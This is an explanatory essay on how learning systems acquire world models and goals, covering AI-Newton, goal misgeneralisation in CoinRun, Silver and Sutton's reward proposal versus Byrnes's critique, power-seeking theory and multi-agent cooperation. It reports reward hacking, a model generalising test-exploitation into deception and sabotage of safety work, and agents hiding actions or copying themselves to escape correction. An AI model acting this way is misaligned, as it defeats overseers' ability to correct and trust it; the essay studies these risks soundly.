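A network can predict legal moves without representing the whole board, because different boards sometimes allow the same moves. Vafa and colleagues found that their Othello transformer scored 0.46 at distinguishing boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 at distinguishing boards with different legal moves. It had apparently learned to represent enough of the board to predict the legal moves, but not always the rest.

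Its score for respecting state was 0.70, no better than the 0.71 of a network without the earlier training. This was a hard test, since each board had an arbitrary answer of 0 or 1. The earlier training raised accuracy from 75% to 96% on a more natural question, which colour has more discs. The network therefore contained much useful information about the board, but it did not consistently generalise from the board as a whole.

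The training games also made a large difference. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), an earlier study by Vafa and others, replaced some of the network's predicted moves with other legal ones. The version trained on random games kept making legal moves almost perfectly, while a version trained on championship games failed immediately. Experts avoid most of the legal positions in Othello, so their games leave large gaps in what a network can learn about the rules.

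Searching for such gaps directly is a stricter test. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2026) describes programs that choose legal chess moves to lead a network into predicting an illegal one. The programs succeeded against every network tested, although better training data and methods made the networks considerably more robust.

In Othello, the state of the board corresponds to a planet's position and velocity, and the rule for flipping discs corresponds to the law of gravitation. Even a network that represented the board perfectly might therefore not have learned the rule. Vafa and colleagues cite research suggesting that an Othello network instead uses a "bag of heuristics", many separate rules of thumb that together give the right board most of the time.

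### AI-Newton

Some systems write their findings as formulas, so nobody has to extract the law from a neural network. In *AI-Newton*, Fang, Jian and colleagues (2025) gave such a system 46 simulated experiments with balls, springs and slopes. The experiments included collisions, falling balls, swinging and vibrating combinations, and planets attracting each other. AI-Newton received noisy measurements of positions, lengths and times, but no data on mass, force or energy.

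In each trial, it selects an experiment and a few known concepts, then searches for a combination of those concepts that stays constant or equals zero. It turns useful combinations into new concepts, which it can use in later trials. For example, it defined velocity as the change in position over time, and a ball's mass by how far the ball stretched a standard spring. It found a second definition of mass from the speed at which a ball bounces on a spring. Physicists call the first gravitational mass and the second inertial mass. When the two definitions gave the same values, the system kept only one.

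If a law that worked elsewhere fails in a new experiment, AI-Newton tries adding a term. It first found that kinetic energy, the energy of motion, stays constant overall in elastic collisions. This fails for a ball on a spring. Suppose the ball's mass m is 1, the spring's stiffness k is 4, and someone releases the ball after stretching the spring by x = 1:

| Stretch x | m · v² | k · x² | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
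| 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.6 | 2.56 | 1.44 | 4 |
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

Adding k · x² makes the total constant again. Textbooks use half of each quantity, so AI-Newton's laws differ from the usual ones by a factor of two. AI-Newton reached a general law of energy conservation by adding similar terms for gravity. It also recovered Newton's second law, which relates force to acceleration, and the law of gravitation. It formed about 90 concepts and 50 general laws per run on average, using up to 1,200 trials.

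Fang and colleagues say that the system had no prior physical knowledge. It had no physical formulas to copy, but its designers gave it a language well suited to Newtonian mechanics:

- They sorted objects into types and chose what to measure for each type.
- They limited formulas to basic arithmetic, whole-number powers and rates of change.
- They provided templates for concepts, including fixed properties of an object, sums over all objects and universal constants.
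- They decided that a law states either that something stays constant or that it equals zero.

AI-Newton's designers also supplied some simple formula shapes to try first, including α·x·y² + β·z·w², where the system chooses which concepts replace x, y, z and w. If x is mass, y is velocity, z is stiffness and w is stretch, this is the energy of a ball on a spring. AI-Newton still had to discover those concepts and where they belonged, which is a substantial achievement, but its designers made the search much easier by including the right shape among the first to try.

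### How to test a claimed discovery

A discovered law should also hold in conditions that the system did not use to find it, such as a star with a different mass. The orbit network of Vafa and colleagues failed a test of this kind. AI-Newton did better, because its general laws held across several experiments and it could apply them to complicated systems of balls and springs. But all of its experiments involved the same few kinds of object and force. Testing it with friction or magnets would show whether its language was general or suited only to the original problems.

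The system should also find the law without having the answer in its training data. This is difficult to arrange for language models, which are trained on physics textbooks. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) addresses this with 15 simulated rooms. One has ordinary physics, and each of the others changes one physical law, so a model that repeats the textbook law will get the changed one wrong.

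Another approach is to train a model only on old texts, as *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) does. Researchers could then ask it to work out something scientists discovered later, such as general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Later writing can end up in the training data by mistake, so the study asks the model about historical events. Correct answers about events after the cutoff suggest a leak. Even without a leak, such a model would start from all the physics published by 1913, so success would show discovery but not learning from first principles.

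The most convincing test of a proposed law is to use it to predict the result of an observation that nobody has made. In 1846, the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier used Newton's law and irregularities in the orbit of Uranus to calculate where an unknown planet should be, and observers found Neptune within a degree of that position. Such a test can also expose the limits of a good law. Similar reasoning about Mercury led Le Verrier to predict a planet that doesn't exist, and general relativity later explained Mercury's orbit instead.

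Recovering a known law is easier than discovering a new one, partly because researchers can recognise success. They can adjust the training until the right formula appears, or probe a network for force because they already know that force matters. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their probes depend on this knowledge. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) mentions AI Feynman, a program that recovered equations from a famous set of physics lectures, but treats the first AI discovery to transform physics as still to come. AI-Newton could not have made such a discovery from its 46 experiments, because its designers generated all the data from known equations.

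## Where does a self-taught system get its goals?

A system that discovers a law of nature can predict what will happen, but the law does not determine what the system should try to bring about. Imagine a room of nine squares, three by three, with a green door in the top right corner and a red door in the bottom left. A robot starts in the centre, moves one square at a time, and stops when it reaches a door. Two agents explore this room until each can predict the result of every move. One receives a reward of 1 at the green door and −1 at the red door, and the other receives the opposite. For both, a reward loses a tenth of its value with every move after the first. If they choose well from then on, their possible first moves have these values:

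| First move | Leads to | Value for the first agent | Value for the second agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Top middle | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| Right | Middle right | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| Down | Bottom middle | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Left | Middle left | 0.73 | 0.90 |

Moving up, for example, puts the first agent one move from the green door, so the reward is worth 0.9. Moving down leaves it three moves away, so the reward is worth 0.9³ ≈ 0.73.

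The agents make the same predictions about where every move leads, but one goes to the green door and the other to the red. Like the chess program that learned to lose, both are right about their world, so more exploration would not make them choose the same door. A third agent with the same knowledge but no reward would have no reason to prefer one move over another.

Knowledge limits which goals are possible. An agent that can't detect people can't try to help them, but one that can might use this ability to help, avoid or trap them.

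### Where rewards come from

The simplest source of reward is a rule that designers write. AlphaZero's designers wanted it to win, and they could define winning exactly. Outside board games, a rule often stands in for something harder to define. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Steven Byrnes (2025) mentions a boat-racing game in which an agent collected points by spinning in circles while on fire instead of following the course. When an agent earns reward in a way its designers didn't want, researchers call it reward hacking or specification gaming.

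Rewards can also come from measurements. Silver and Sutton list dozens of candidates, including exam results, energy consumption, profit and carbon dioxide levels. They cite an argument that even one such signal could produce broad intelligence if an agent pursued it effectively enough, since a simple goal in a complex world can require many skills. A sensor can measure carbon dioxide, but people still make the most important choice, which is whether the agent gets more reward when the level rises or when it falls.

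A third source of goals is human feedback. Silver and Sutton object to experts judging actions in advance, but they would accept a person's report of how a cake tasted, because it measures a consequence. However, the report is still a human judgement.

Curiosity requires no judgement of particular actions, but in the nine-square room it would run out as soon as the agent could predict the result of every move. It could last much longer in a world as large as ours, but it would give the agent no reason to use what it learned except to learn more.

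### Rewards that evolve

Evolution can give a system goals that nobody chose. In *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution* (1992), Ackley and Littman asked whether simulated organisms could learn with natural selection as the only feedback. Each organism inherited one network that evaluated its situation and another that chose its actions. During its life, it learned to choose actions that led to situations the first network rated highly. Populations that both learned and evolved survived to the end of the simulation more often than populations that did only one.

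Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, gave this idea a mathematical form. They defined the best reward function as

r* = the r that maximises the average of F(h) over the environments E

Here h is the life history of an agent that learns from reward function r in environment E, and F is its fitness, a score for how well that life went. The agent learns only from r, not from F, so a reward function is good if agents that pursue it have high fitness.

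In one experiment, an agent lived in a grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rose by 1 for each time step in which it was not hungry, and eating relieved hunger for one step. Water added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. The researchers tested 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned a reward to every combination of hunger and thirst. This one gave the highest fitness:

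| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agent was hungry most of the time, so the top row mattered most. Drinking raised the reward from −0.05 to −0.01, enough to make the agent travel back and forth between food and water. Every reward function that did better than the best one based only on fitness also penalised thirst. But if the penalty was too large, the agent drank so often that it didn't eat enough.

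Singh and colleagues also found a reward function that encouraged something like curiosity. In another grid, food was inside boxes and escaped soon after a box was opened. In one version, no food appeared during the first half of the agent's life, so nothing it did then could directly raise its fitness. The best reward function still rewarded opening boxes, so the agent practised on empty ones and had learned to open them by the time food appeared.

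In both experiments, a goal appeared that the researchers had not written into the fitness score, though they had written the score and the list of possible reward functions. Kanagawa and Doya (2024), in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action*, did without an explicit score. Their agents gained energy by eating and lost it by moving or simply staying alive. Low energy and old age made death more likely, and high energy made reproduction more likely. Each child inherited its parent's reward function with small random changes:

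reward = w(food) · food eaten + 0.01 · w(action) · strength of movement

The two reward weights, one for food and one for movement, were random at first. Over the generations, agents evolved a positive reward for food, as expected. The reward for movement became slightly negative in some cases, which saves energy, and strongly positive in others. Kanagawa and Doya found the positive movement rewards surprising because they can make agents move too much and search for food inefficiently. Selection therefore doesn't always produce goals a designer would consider sensible.

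People set the conditions for this evolution by deciding how agents gained and lost energy and which two quantities could affect the reward. No agent could have evolved a concern for its neighbours, because the reward formula had no term for them. A richer simulation could remove this restriction, but its designers would still set the conditions that determine which goals survive.

### An agent that ignored the coin

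Even when designers choose a suitable reward, an agent may learn a different goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the player avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training.

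When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still avoided obstacles skilfully, but it usually ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. It had kept its abilities but was apparently pursuing a different goal. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. It differs from reward hacking because the reward was correct, and the agent scored badly on the same measure it had been trained on.

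The cause is the same as in the example of rooks that always move in straight lines. "Get the coin" and "go right" fitted the training levels equally well, so the agent's inductive bias determined which it learned. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, which left open whether the goal was yellow things or lines. When they then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem 89% of the time.

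Different parts of an agent can also generalise differently. Like Dreamer, the CoinRun agent had an actor to choose actions and a critic to estimate future reward. The critic gave high values to places beside the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there. The researchers then made the wall passable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it kept moving right instead of stopping there, so the actor was not aiming for the places the critic valued most. Inspecting a system's value estimates might therefore not reveal what it will do.

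It can be hard to tell a wrong goal from a lack of ability. Langosco and colleagues tested whether an agent's path through a small grid was better explained by an attempt to reach a particular square or by arbitrary habits. When one agent went to the goal's old location, its path was about eight million times more probable if it was trying to reach a square than if it was following arbitrary habits. When another had memorised a single route and got lost from a new starting point, arbitrary habits were the better explanation, by a factor of about 20. This test identifies the goal that best describes an agent's behaviour, but it doesn't show that the network represents that goal.

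More varied training helps. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. Shah and colleagues (2022) found in *Goal Misgeneralization* that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could also find them elsewhere. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent using a new method learned to seek the coin from further experience in the changed levels, without any reward there. The paper also shows why success rates can mislead, since a standard agent got the coin in 59% of the changed levels but a baseline agent got it in 56%.

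In these experiments, the researchers already knew which two goals training had failed to distinguish. Identifying such goals is much harder in a complex environment, where many things may accompany reward. Langosco and colleagues compare the problem to human evolution, which favoured people who left more descendants but produced people who mostly care about other things, such as food and love.

### Silver and Sutton's two-level reward

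Silver and Sutton want agents that pursue measured results but that users can still direct. They propose a reward function that is itself a neural network and combines measurements according to the user's goal. If someone asks for help with fitness, a simplified version might be

reward = w₁ · steps + w₂ · hours of sleep − w₃ · resting heart rate

At the lower level, the agent learns which actions increase this reward. At the upper level, the system adjusts the weights w to increase the user's satisfaction. If the user complains of exhaustion, for example, it might reduce w₁ and increase w₂.

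Silver and Sutton argue that this could make agents safer, because people could gradually correct a bad reward. Their example is an agent that makes paperclips. Its reward would change once people showed concern, before it had used up the Earth's resources. They also expect an agent that learns continually to notice when it is causing distress and change its behaviour. They acknowledge that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment", just as people who set goals for each other can't prevent every unwanted result.

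### Byrnes's reply

Byrnes, who studies how to give AI systems safe motivations, agrees with Silver and Sutton that powerful future systems will probably depend mainly on reinforcement learning. But he argues that their proposal would produce agents that are indifferent to people and cooperate only when it serves their own goals.

Byrnes starts by distinguishing knowing what people want from caring about it. If you see a man queuing for ice cream, you learn what he wants and how to get some yourself. But you will join the queue only if you already want ice cream, or want to do what others do. He thinks most people have innate social drives that make them care about others and about following norms. Chat models get similar tendencies by imitating human writing. An agent trained only on steps, sleep and heart rate would have neither innate social drives nor human writing to imitate.

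He then argues that a sufficiently capable agent could exploit any of the proposed rewards. It could increase the step count by attaching the user's tracker to a paint shaker, or by forcing the user to exercise. If the reward included signs of happiness, it could manipulate or threaten people into showing them. He thinks using feedback to choose among many such reward functions does not help, because all of them would lead to dangerous behaviour.

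The paint shaker example alone doesn't refute the proposal. The user would probably notice and complain, which would lead the system to reduce the weight on steps, as Silver and Sutton intend. Byrnes accepts that such corrections work now and will keep working for some time. He worries about agents capable enough to anticipate a correction and prevent it, for example by hiding what they are doing or copying themselves to other computers. The dispute is therefore mainly about whether designers can find a safe reward function before agents reach that point.

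Among several objections in the comments on Byrnes's post, one reader argued that reward hacking would also make agents less useful. A research agent rewarded for impressive papers might write papers that look good but are wrong, so companies would have to solve the problem before they could build very capable systems. Byrnes replied that people could wait for results before giving a reward. If the task is to earn a billion dollars, they can check the bank account. This might produce a very profitable agent that would still take control of the reward if it could. He agreed that the method would not work for research on AI safety, where people can be persuaded by bad arguments. The commenter was more optimistic than Byrnes that checking such research would be easier than doing it.

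Another objection was that human feedback would prevent the cruder forms of coercion. Early in training, an agent would be too weak to force anyone to approve of it, and its attempts would earn negative feedback. The commenter thought the agent was more likely to learn some strange substitute for human approval, much as the CoinRun agent learned to go right. Byrnes replied that a good learner revises its early lessons. A chess program learns that losing its queen is usually bad, but later learns when to sacrifice it. He added that an agent that keeps learning will usually correct a misgeneralised goal after acting on it and receiving a poor reward. The exceptions are actions it cannot undo, such as changing its own reward function, and situations it deliberately avoids.

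A third commenter doubted that an agent could learn to care about the outside world from its own rewards. The agent might instead learn to seek the reward signal itself, as an addict seeks a drug. The commenter thought people care about real outcomes largely because evolution and culture shaped them. Byrnes answered that evolution works partly by giving animals innate rewards, and that many people avoid addictive drugs because they know the effects. He argued that an agent could similarly value the things that had led to reward and reject a chance to tamper with the signal. He thinks that a suitable reward function probably exists, since some people are both capable and kind, but that nobody yet knows how to write one.

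Byrnes makes a strong case that a measurement of welfare is not the same as welfare, and that adjusting the weights does not remove the difference. He gives much less support for his claim that a seemingly kind agent of this type would almost certainly be pretending. The claim depends on how future agents generalise, which he infers from examples and his theory of the human brain. Silver and Sutton have no experiment to support their optimism either, and their proposal is too brief to test as written.

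### When cheating spreads

Experiments with language models suggest that a flawed reward can affect behaviour beyond the task it applies to. In 2025, Anthropic reported that a model that learned to exploit flawed tests in its programming exercises also began to misbehave in ways the exercises had not rewarded, including deception and attempts to undermine safety work. This other misbehaviour was much less common when the training instructions presented exploiting the tests as acceptable.

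One plausible explanation is that the model had learned from human writing that people who cheat in one way often behave badly in others. If the instructions permitted the exploit, using it no longer suggested a dishonest character. An agent that had never seen human writing would not have learned this association, so the finding does not show that it would develop the same behaviour. Such an agent might generalise from its exploits in ways harder for people to predict.

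### Why different goals can favour the same means

Agents with very different goals may still behave alike in some respects. Steve Omohundro, in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), argued that most goals would give a capable system reasons to protect itself, acquire resources and stop others from changing its goals. Philosophers call this idea instrumental convergence. Byrnes gives the example of an agent with five years to teach someone Spanish. Even if it didn't value money for its own sake, it might collect as much as possible to hire tutors, fund research into teaching or bribe the examiner.

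Alexander Turner and colleagues put part of the argument into mathematical form in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). A simple case shows how it works. Suppose an agent must choose between two doors. One leads to a single room, and the other leads to a corridor with five rooms. The agent will choose one room and stay there. If each room's reward is an independent random number from the same range, each of the six rooms is equally likely to be the best, so

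chance that the best choice is the corridor = 5/6 ≈ 83%

With 99 rooms off the corridor, the chance would be 99%. If the single room represented being switched off, most of the possible rewards would favour avoiding it, although none of them is defined in terms of survival. Turner and colleagues proved similar but more general results for environments in which one choice leaves more options open than another.

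The calculation depends on how designers assign rewards. If they gave a high reward for switching off when asked, the single room would be the best choice despite the number of alternatives. The calculation also depends on how much time the agent has. Byrnes acknowledges that an agent asked to improve someone's fitness over the next hour would have less reason to gather power than one with years to do it, but says that such short-term goals would also prevent the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want.

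The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow examined the broader argument in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) by asking what a rational agent would tend to choose if its desires were random. He found that such an agent would tend to keep more choices available later, preserve its present desires and leave less to chance. But he did not find a general tendency to acquire resources, improve itself or preserve itself. He concluded that the tendencies he did find give, at best, weak support to the claim that superintelligent machines would probably cause a catastrophe.

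Gallow's result weakens the argument from random goals, but it does not establish what trained agents will do. Designers choose the rewards and training environments, so these agents' goals will not be random. Power-seeking could become rarer if designers reward agents for accepting correction, or more common if they reward agents for profit over many years. The example of the doors also has only one agent. Where other agents can help or retaliate, taking resources from them may work less well than cooperating.

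## Do cooperation and norms arise among agents without human examples?

Cooperation could arise from reinforcement learning alone, without human examples or rewards for kindness, if cooperating can earn agents more reward than taking resources from others. Researchers have tested this with agents that learn from scratch in simple games, and the results depend heavily on what the designers built in.

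### The prisoner's dilemma

In a social dilemma, each individual gains by acting selfishly, but everyone is worse off if they all do so. The best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, give these payoffs:

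| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A defects | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 4 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is therefore better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so two self-interested players get 1 each when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

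Repetition can change this. Suppose the players meet again and again, and B cooperates until A defects, then defects forever. Each round counts for γ times as much as the one before it, where γ is between 0 and 1. A's total payoff is then

- if A always cooperates: 3 + 3γ + 3γ² + … = 3 / (1 − γ)
- if A defects from now on: 4 + γ + γ² + … = 4 + γ / (1 − γ)

When the discount factor γ is 0.9, cooperating is worth 30 and defecting 13, but when γ is 0.2, cooperating is worth 3.75 and defecting 4.25. Cooperating is worth more whenever γ is above one third, meaning that players give enough weight to future rewards.

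But if B always defects, A's best reply is still to defect, however patient A is. Repetition makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it, and agents that learn by trial and error have to discover it. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) describes simulations in which two learners ended up cooperating often, rarely or never, depending on how quickly they learned and how much they valued the future. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) derives mathematical conditions under which such learning leads self-interested agents to cooperate, and also finds that they must value the future over short-term temptation.

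### Fighting over apples

In real dilemmas, people also have to learn how to cooperate or defect, which can take skill. Leibo and colleagues therefore built a video game called Gathering, in which two agents collect apples worth 1 point each. An agent can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other agent from the game for a while. This earns no points but leaves all the apples to the attacker.

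Agents competing for apples could use a beam to remove a rival temporarily. After 40 million steps of training, they used the beam more in worlds where apples grew back slowly or a hit removed the rival for longer. The designers supplied the beam and the scarcity but did not reward the agents for fighting.

More patient agents were more aggressive in Gathering, because firing the beam takes time now but brings extra apples later. Patience favours cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but only because a partner may retaliate later.

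Greater ability did not reliably make agents more cooperative either. Larger networks helped agents learn whichever behaviour was more complicated. Agents with larger networks were more aggressive in Gathering, because hitting a moving rival is harder than picking apples. They were more cooperative in Wolfpack, a second game where hunting together is the harder skill and two wolves earn more if both are near the prey when one catches it.

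### Teamwork in hide-and-seek

Designers can remove the conflict within a group by giving all its members the same reward. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), using a game of hide-and-seek between teams of one to three agents. Every hider received a reward of 1 if no seeker could see any hider, and −1 otherwise. The seekers received the opposite. The simulated world contained walls, boxes and ramps, and agents could grab objects or lock them in place.

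The teams went through six stages, each a response to the one before:

1. Seekers chased hiders, who ran away.
2. After about 25 million games, hiders built shelters by moving boxes together and locking them.
3. After another 75 million, seekers used ramps to climb over the walls.
4. About 10 million games later, hiders moved the ramps to the edge of the play area and locked them before building a shelter.
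5. By 380 million games, seekers had learned to climb a locked ramp onto a box and "surf" the box to the shelter. This worked because the simulator let agents push themselves along while standing on an object they were holding.
6. Hiders locked all the boxes before building.

Baker and colleagues expected the fourth stage to be the last. The agents received no direct reward for using boxes or ramps, so the tool use came from competition. The hiders also divided the work, often bringing one box each to the building site. Teams of two locked 25% more boxes than a lone hider during the preparation period, and teams of three locked 36% more.

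This is good evidence that agents can learn to coordinate without examples, but the hiders shared a reward, so they had no reason to betray each other. Shared rewards can also lead an agent to do nothing, because it still benefits from the others' work.

### Cooperation from varied partners

Recent work has produced cooperation between agents that each pursue only their own reward. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained agents on a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Each agent played half its games against another learner and half against simple programs, each with its own random probabilities of cooperating in the first round and after each possible result of the previous round. The agents had to work out during the game which kind of opponent they faced.

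These agents learned to cooperate with each other. But agents ended up defecting if they trained only with another learner, or if the researchers told them who their opponent was. Weis and colleagues explain the difference in three steps, each of which they tested separately.

An agent trained against varied opponents learns to adapt within a game, which leaves it open to extortion. Suppose its opponent cooperates 60% of the time after the agent cooperates, and always defects after the agent defects. With the payoffs above, the agent's best long-run reply is to keep cooperating, which earns it an average of 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 points per round instead of the 1 it would get by always defecting. The opponent averages 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 4 = 3.4. When two agents that have learned extortion train against each other, each pushes the other into cooperating more.

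The designers supplied the varied partners and the long games, but the rewards did not favour cooperation for its own sake. Cooperation emerged as agents tried to exploit their partners. But the game has only two actions, and it is unclear whether the same process would work in a world as complicated as Gathering, where agents must also learn how to cooperate.

Other recent methods give agents more built-in structure. *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) uses a game in which an agent can give up a small reward to give another agent a larger one. Agents trained by a standard method learned to give nothing, while agents with two extra modules for assigning reputations learned to cooperate from scratch. The designers decided that agents would have reputations, and training determined which behaviour earned a good one.

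### Adding a dislike of inequality

In larger groups, it's harder to retaliate against one selfish member. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) studied two five-player dilemmas of this kind in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clean a polluted river, which earns no reward. In Harvest, apples grow back faster near other apples, and a patch that agents strip bare never recovers. In both games, an agent can give up 1 point to make another agent lose 50.

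Ordinary self-interested agents did badly in both. Hughes and colleagues then changed the reward, using a formula that economists had developed to describe human behaviour:

uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) · Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) · Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

Here rᵢ is the agent's own reward, rⱼ is another agent's, N is the number of agents, and each sum is over the others. The α term penalises having less than others, a crude form of envy. The β term penalises having more, a crude form of guilt. Suppose one agent has 6 apples and the other four have 2 each. With α at 5 and β at 0.05, the values that gave the strongest results, the richest agent's reward falls from 6 to 5.8, while each of the others drops from 2 to −3. (The games used running averages of recent rewards, since agents collect apples at different times.)

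Guilt and envy helped in different games. In Cleanup, groups of five guilty agents did well, with two of them regularly cleaning the river, while envy didn't help. In Harvest, guilt helped only a little, but a single envious agent could protect the orchard by fining those who took too much. The fines wasted much of the reward. Guilt avoided this loss in Cleanup, but selfish agents could easily exploit guilty ones, so most of the group had to have it.

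Both penalties worked largely because they came quickly. Without them, an agent that overharvests would have to connect its actions with a shortage that comes much later. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the guilt penalty, its benefit disappeared.

### Evolving a reward for others' success

Hughes and colleagues wrote the social feelings themselves. Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, tried to evolve them in the same two games. Each agent's total reward was

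total reward = own apples and fines + u(recent rewards of all five players)

The function u was a tiny neural network that could evolve to reward or penalise other agents' success. Learning adjusted the agents' behaviour and selection adjusted the reward function, as in the single-agent experiments with evolved rewards.

In one version, each agent had its own reward network, and the networks whose agents collected the most reward were more likely to spread. When the researchers grouped agents at random, this version did no better in Cleanup than having no social reward, and the groups collected almost no apples. Evolutionary theory predicts this failure, because an agent whose network rewards cleaning lets the other four eat more apples but ends up with fewer than they do, so its network is less likely to spread.

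Wang and colleagues found two solutions to the problem. One was to group the most cooperative agents together, so that they benefited from each other's help. The other was to give all five players in a game the same reward network and score that network by the group's total reward, so that a network that encouraged free-riding scored lower. The agents' behaviour still evolved according to individual reward. With shared networks, randomly chosen groups did as well as those with the hand-coded dislike of inequality.

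Wang and colleagues interpret the network that evolved in Cleanup as making other agents' rewards rewarding in themselves. The solution in Harvest was more complicated. The designers didn't choose these preferences directly, but they gave every agent perfect information about the others' rewards, built that information into the reward formula, and selected networks that benefited the group.

### Learning to enforce a taboo

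Groups also rely on rules, and many human rules seem pointless, such as which colours to wear to a funeral. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020) tested whether such rules could help agents learn useful ones. Eight agents at a time collected berries of 24 colours, worth 4 points each. One colour was poisonous and, after 100 steps, reduced the value of every later berry to 1 point. The delay made it hard to identify the cause.

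The researchers compared groups with no taboo, a taboo on the poisonous berry, and taboos on both the poisonous berry and a harmless one. An agent that ate a forbidden berry changed colour in the eyes of the others, who could punish it with a beam:

| Target | Punisher's reward | Target's reward | Group's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that broke a taboo | +15 | −35 | −20 |
| Any other agent | −20 | −35 | −55 |

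Agents without a taboo never learned to avoid the poisonous berries. A taboo gave agents an immediate reason to avoid them, because if the chance of punishment was above about 11%, the expected fine was larger than the 4 points from eating a berry. Agents with a taboo first learned not to punish those who had done nothing wrong, then to punish offenders, and finally to avoid the forbidden berries.

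Adding the pointless taboo improved this learning. Agents with two taboos ate less poison, and once they had learned to punish accurately, they didn't relapse into punishing at random, as some groups with one taboo did. This is probably because more offences early in training gave agents more chances to learn how to punish, a skill they could use to enforce both rules.

However, the extra taboo raised the group's total reward only during the middle of training. Enforcing a useless rule reduces reward, and this loss can outweigh the benefit once agents have learned the useful rule. *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, the 2022 journal version, reports in its abstract that the extra taboo improved overall returns, without limiting this to the middle of training.

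The environment defined both taboos, marked offenders and rewarded agents for punishing them. The agents learned to enforce and obey the rules, but Köster and colleagues acknowledge that they did not show how the rules could arise.

In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021), agents could see every punishment in the group, and each had a module that learned to classify behaviour as approved or disapproved. The groups developed norms without being given a list of forbidden acts. But the designers had given the agents a motive to punish in line with the group. This motive favours agreement regardless of a rule's content, so it can spread harmful or pointless rules as well as useful ones.

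### Invented codes

Agents that benefit from sharing information can invent signals to do so, as several studies cited by Baker and colleagues found, but their codes often differ from human languages. In 2017, Kottur and colleagues trained two agents to exchange symbols about objects with different shapes, colours and styles. With a large vocabulary, the answering agent could give every object its own symbol, so it had no word for "green". The agents developed separate words for each property only when the researchers restricted the vocabulary and removed the answering agent's memory of the conversation.

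Human languages also tend to use short words for common things. Chaabouni and colleagues found in 2019 that their agents did the opposite and used the longest messages for the most frequent items. The agents faced no penalty for long messages, which were easier for the listener to tell apart. When the researchers added a penalty for length, the agents developed more efficient codes. Features of language that seem natural may therefore depend on human limits that artificial agents lack.

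### Groups of language models

Language models can also settle on shared conventions. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes experiments in which a small committed group of models overturned a convention that the rest had established. These experiments can show how conventions spread, but they are poor evidence about what agents would do without human examples, because the models had been trained on countless examples of human agreement, politeness and punishment.

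*NormGym* (2026) reduces the problem by using made-up rules, which a model can't simply recall from its training text. A newcomer joins a simulated community and has to infer a hidden rule from what the others do and which actions they punish. Some rules restrict where an agent may go, and others require it to queue in a zigzag or staircase shape. The model may still know from its training text that communities have rules and punish people who break them.

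### Helpful behaviour, shared rules and concern for others

Behaviour that benefits others is the easiest of these to produce. Weis and colleagues' agents cooperated, and the hiders protected teammates, because doing so increased their own rewards. Their behaviour could change if the rewards changed, and in Gathering, similar self-interest led agents to attack.

A shared rule requires more than similar behaviour. Female fruit flies that watch others choose mates later prefer males of the same colour, and *Normative Expectations in Human and Nonhuman Animals* asks whether such a local tradition is enough to count as a norm. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) defines a norm more strictly, as a pattern that the group supports by customary approval or punishment, and a convention as a pattern that spreads through precedent. By this definition,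 the berry-eating agents learned to maintain norms, but they received the rules and a reward for enforcing them. Vinitsky's agents developed the content of their rules themselves, but they had a built-in motive to agree on it.

Concern for others means treating their welfare as an end in itself. *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* similarly distinguishes following a norm for its own sake from following it out of fear of punishment, and suggests measuring how much compliance depends on outside rewards. The berry-eating agents were trained only with outside rewards, which gave them no reason to care whether another agent ate poison.

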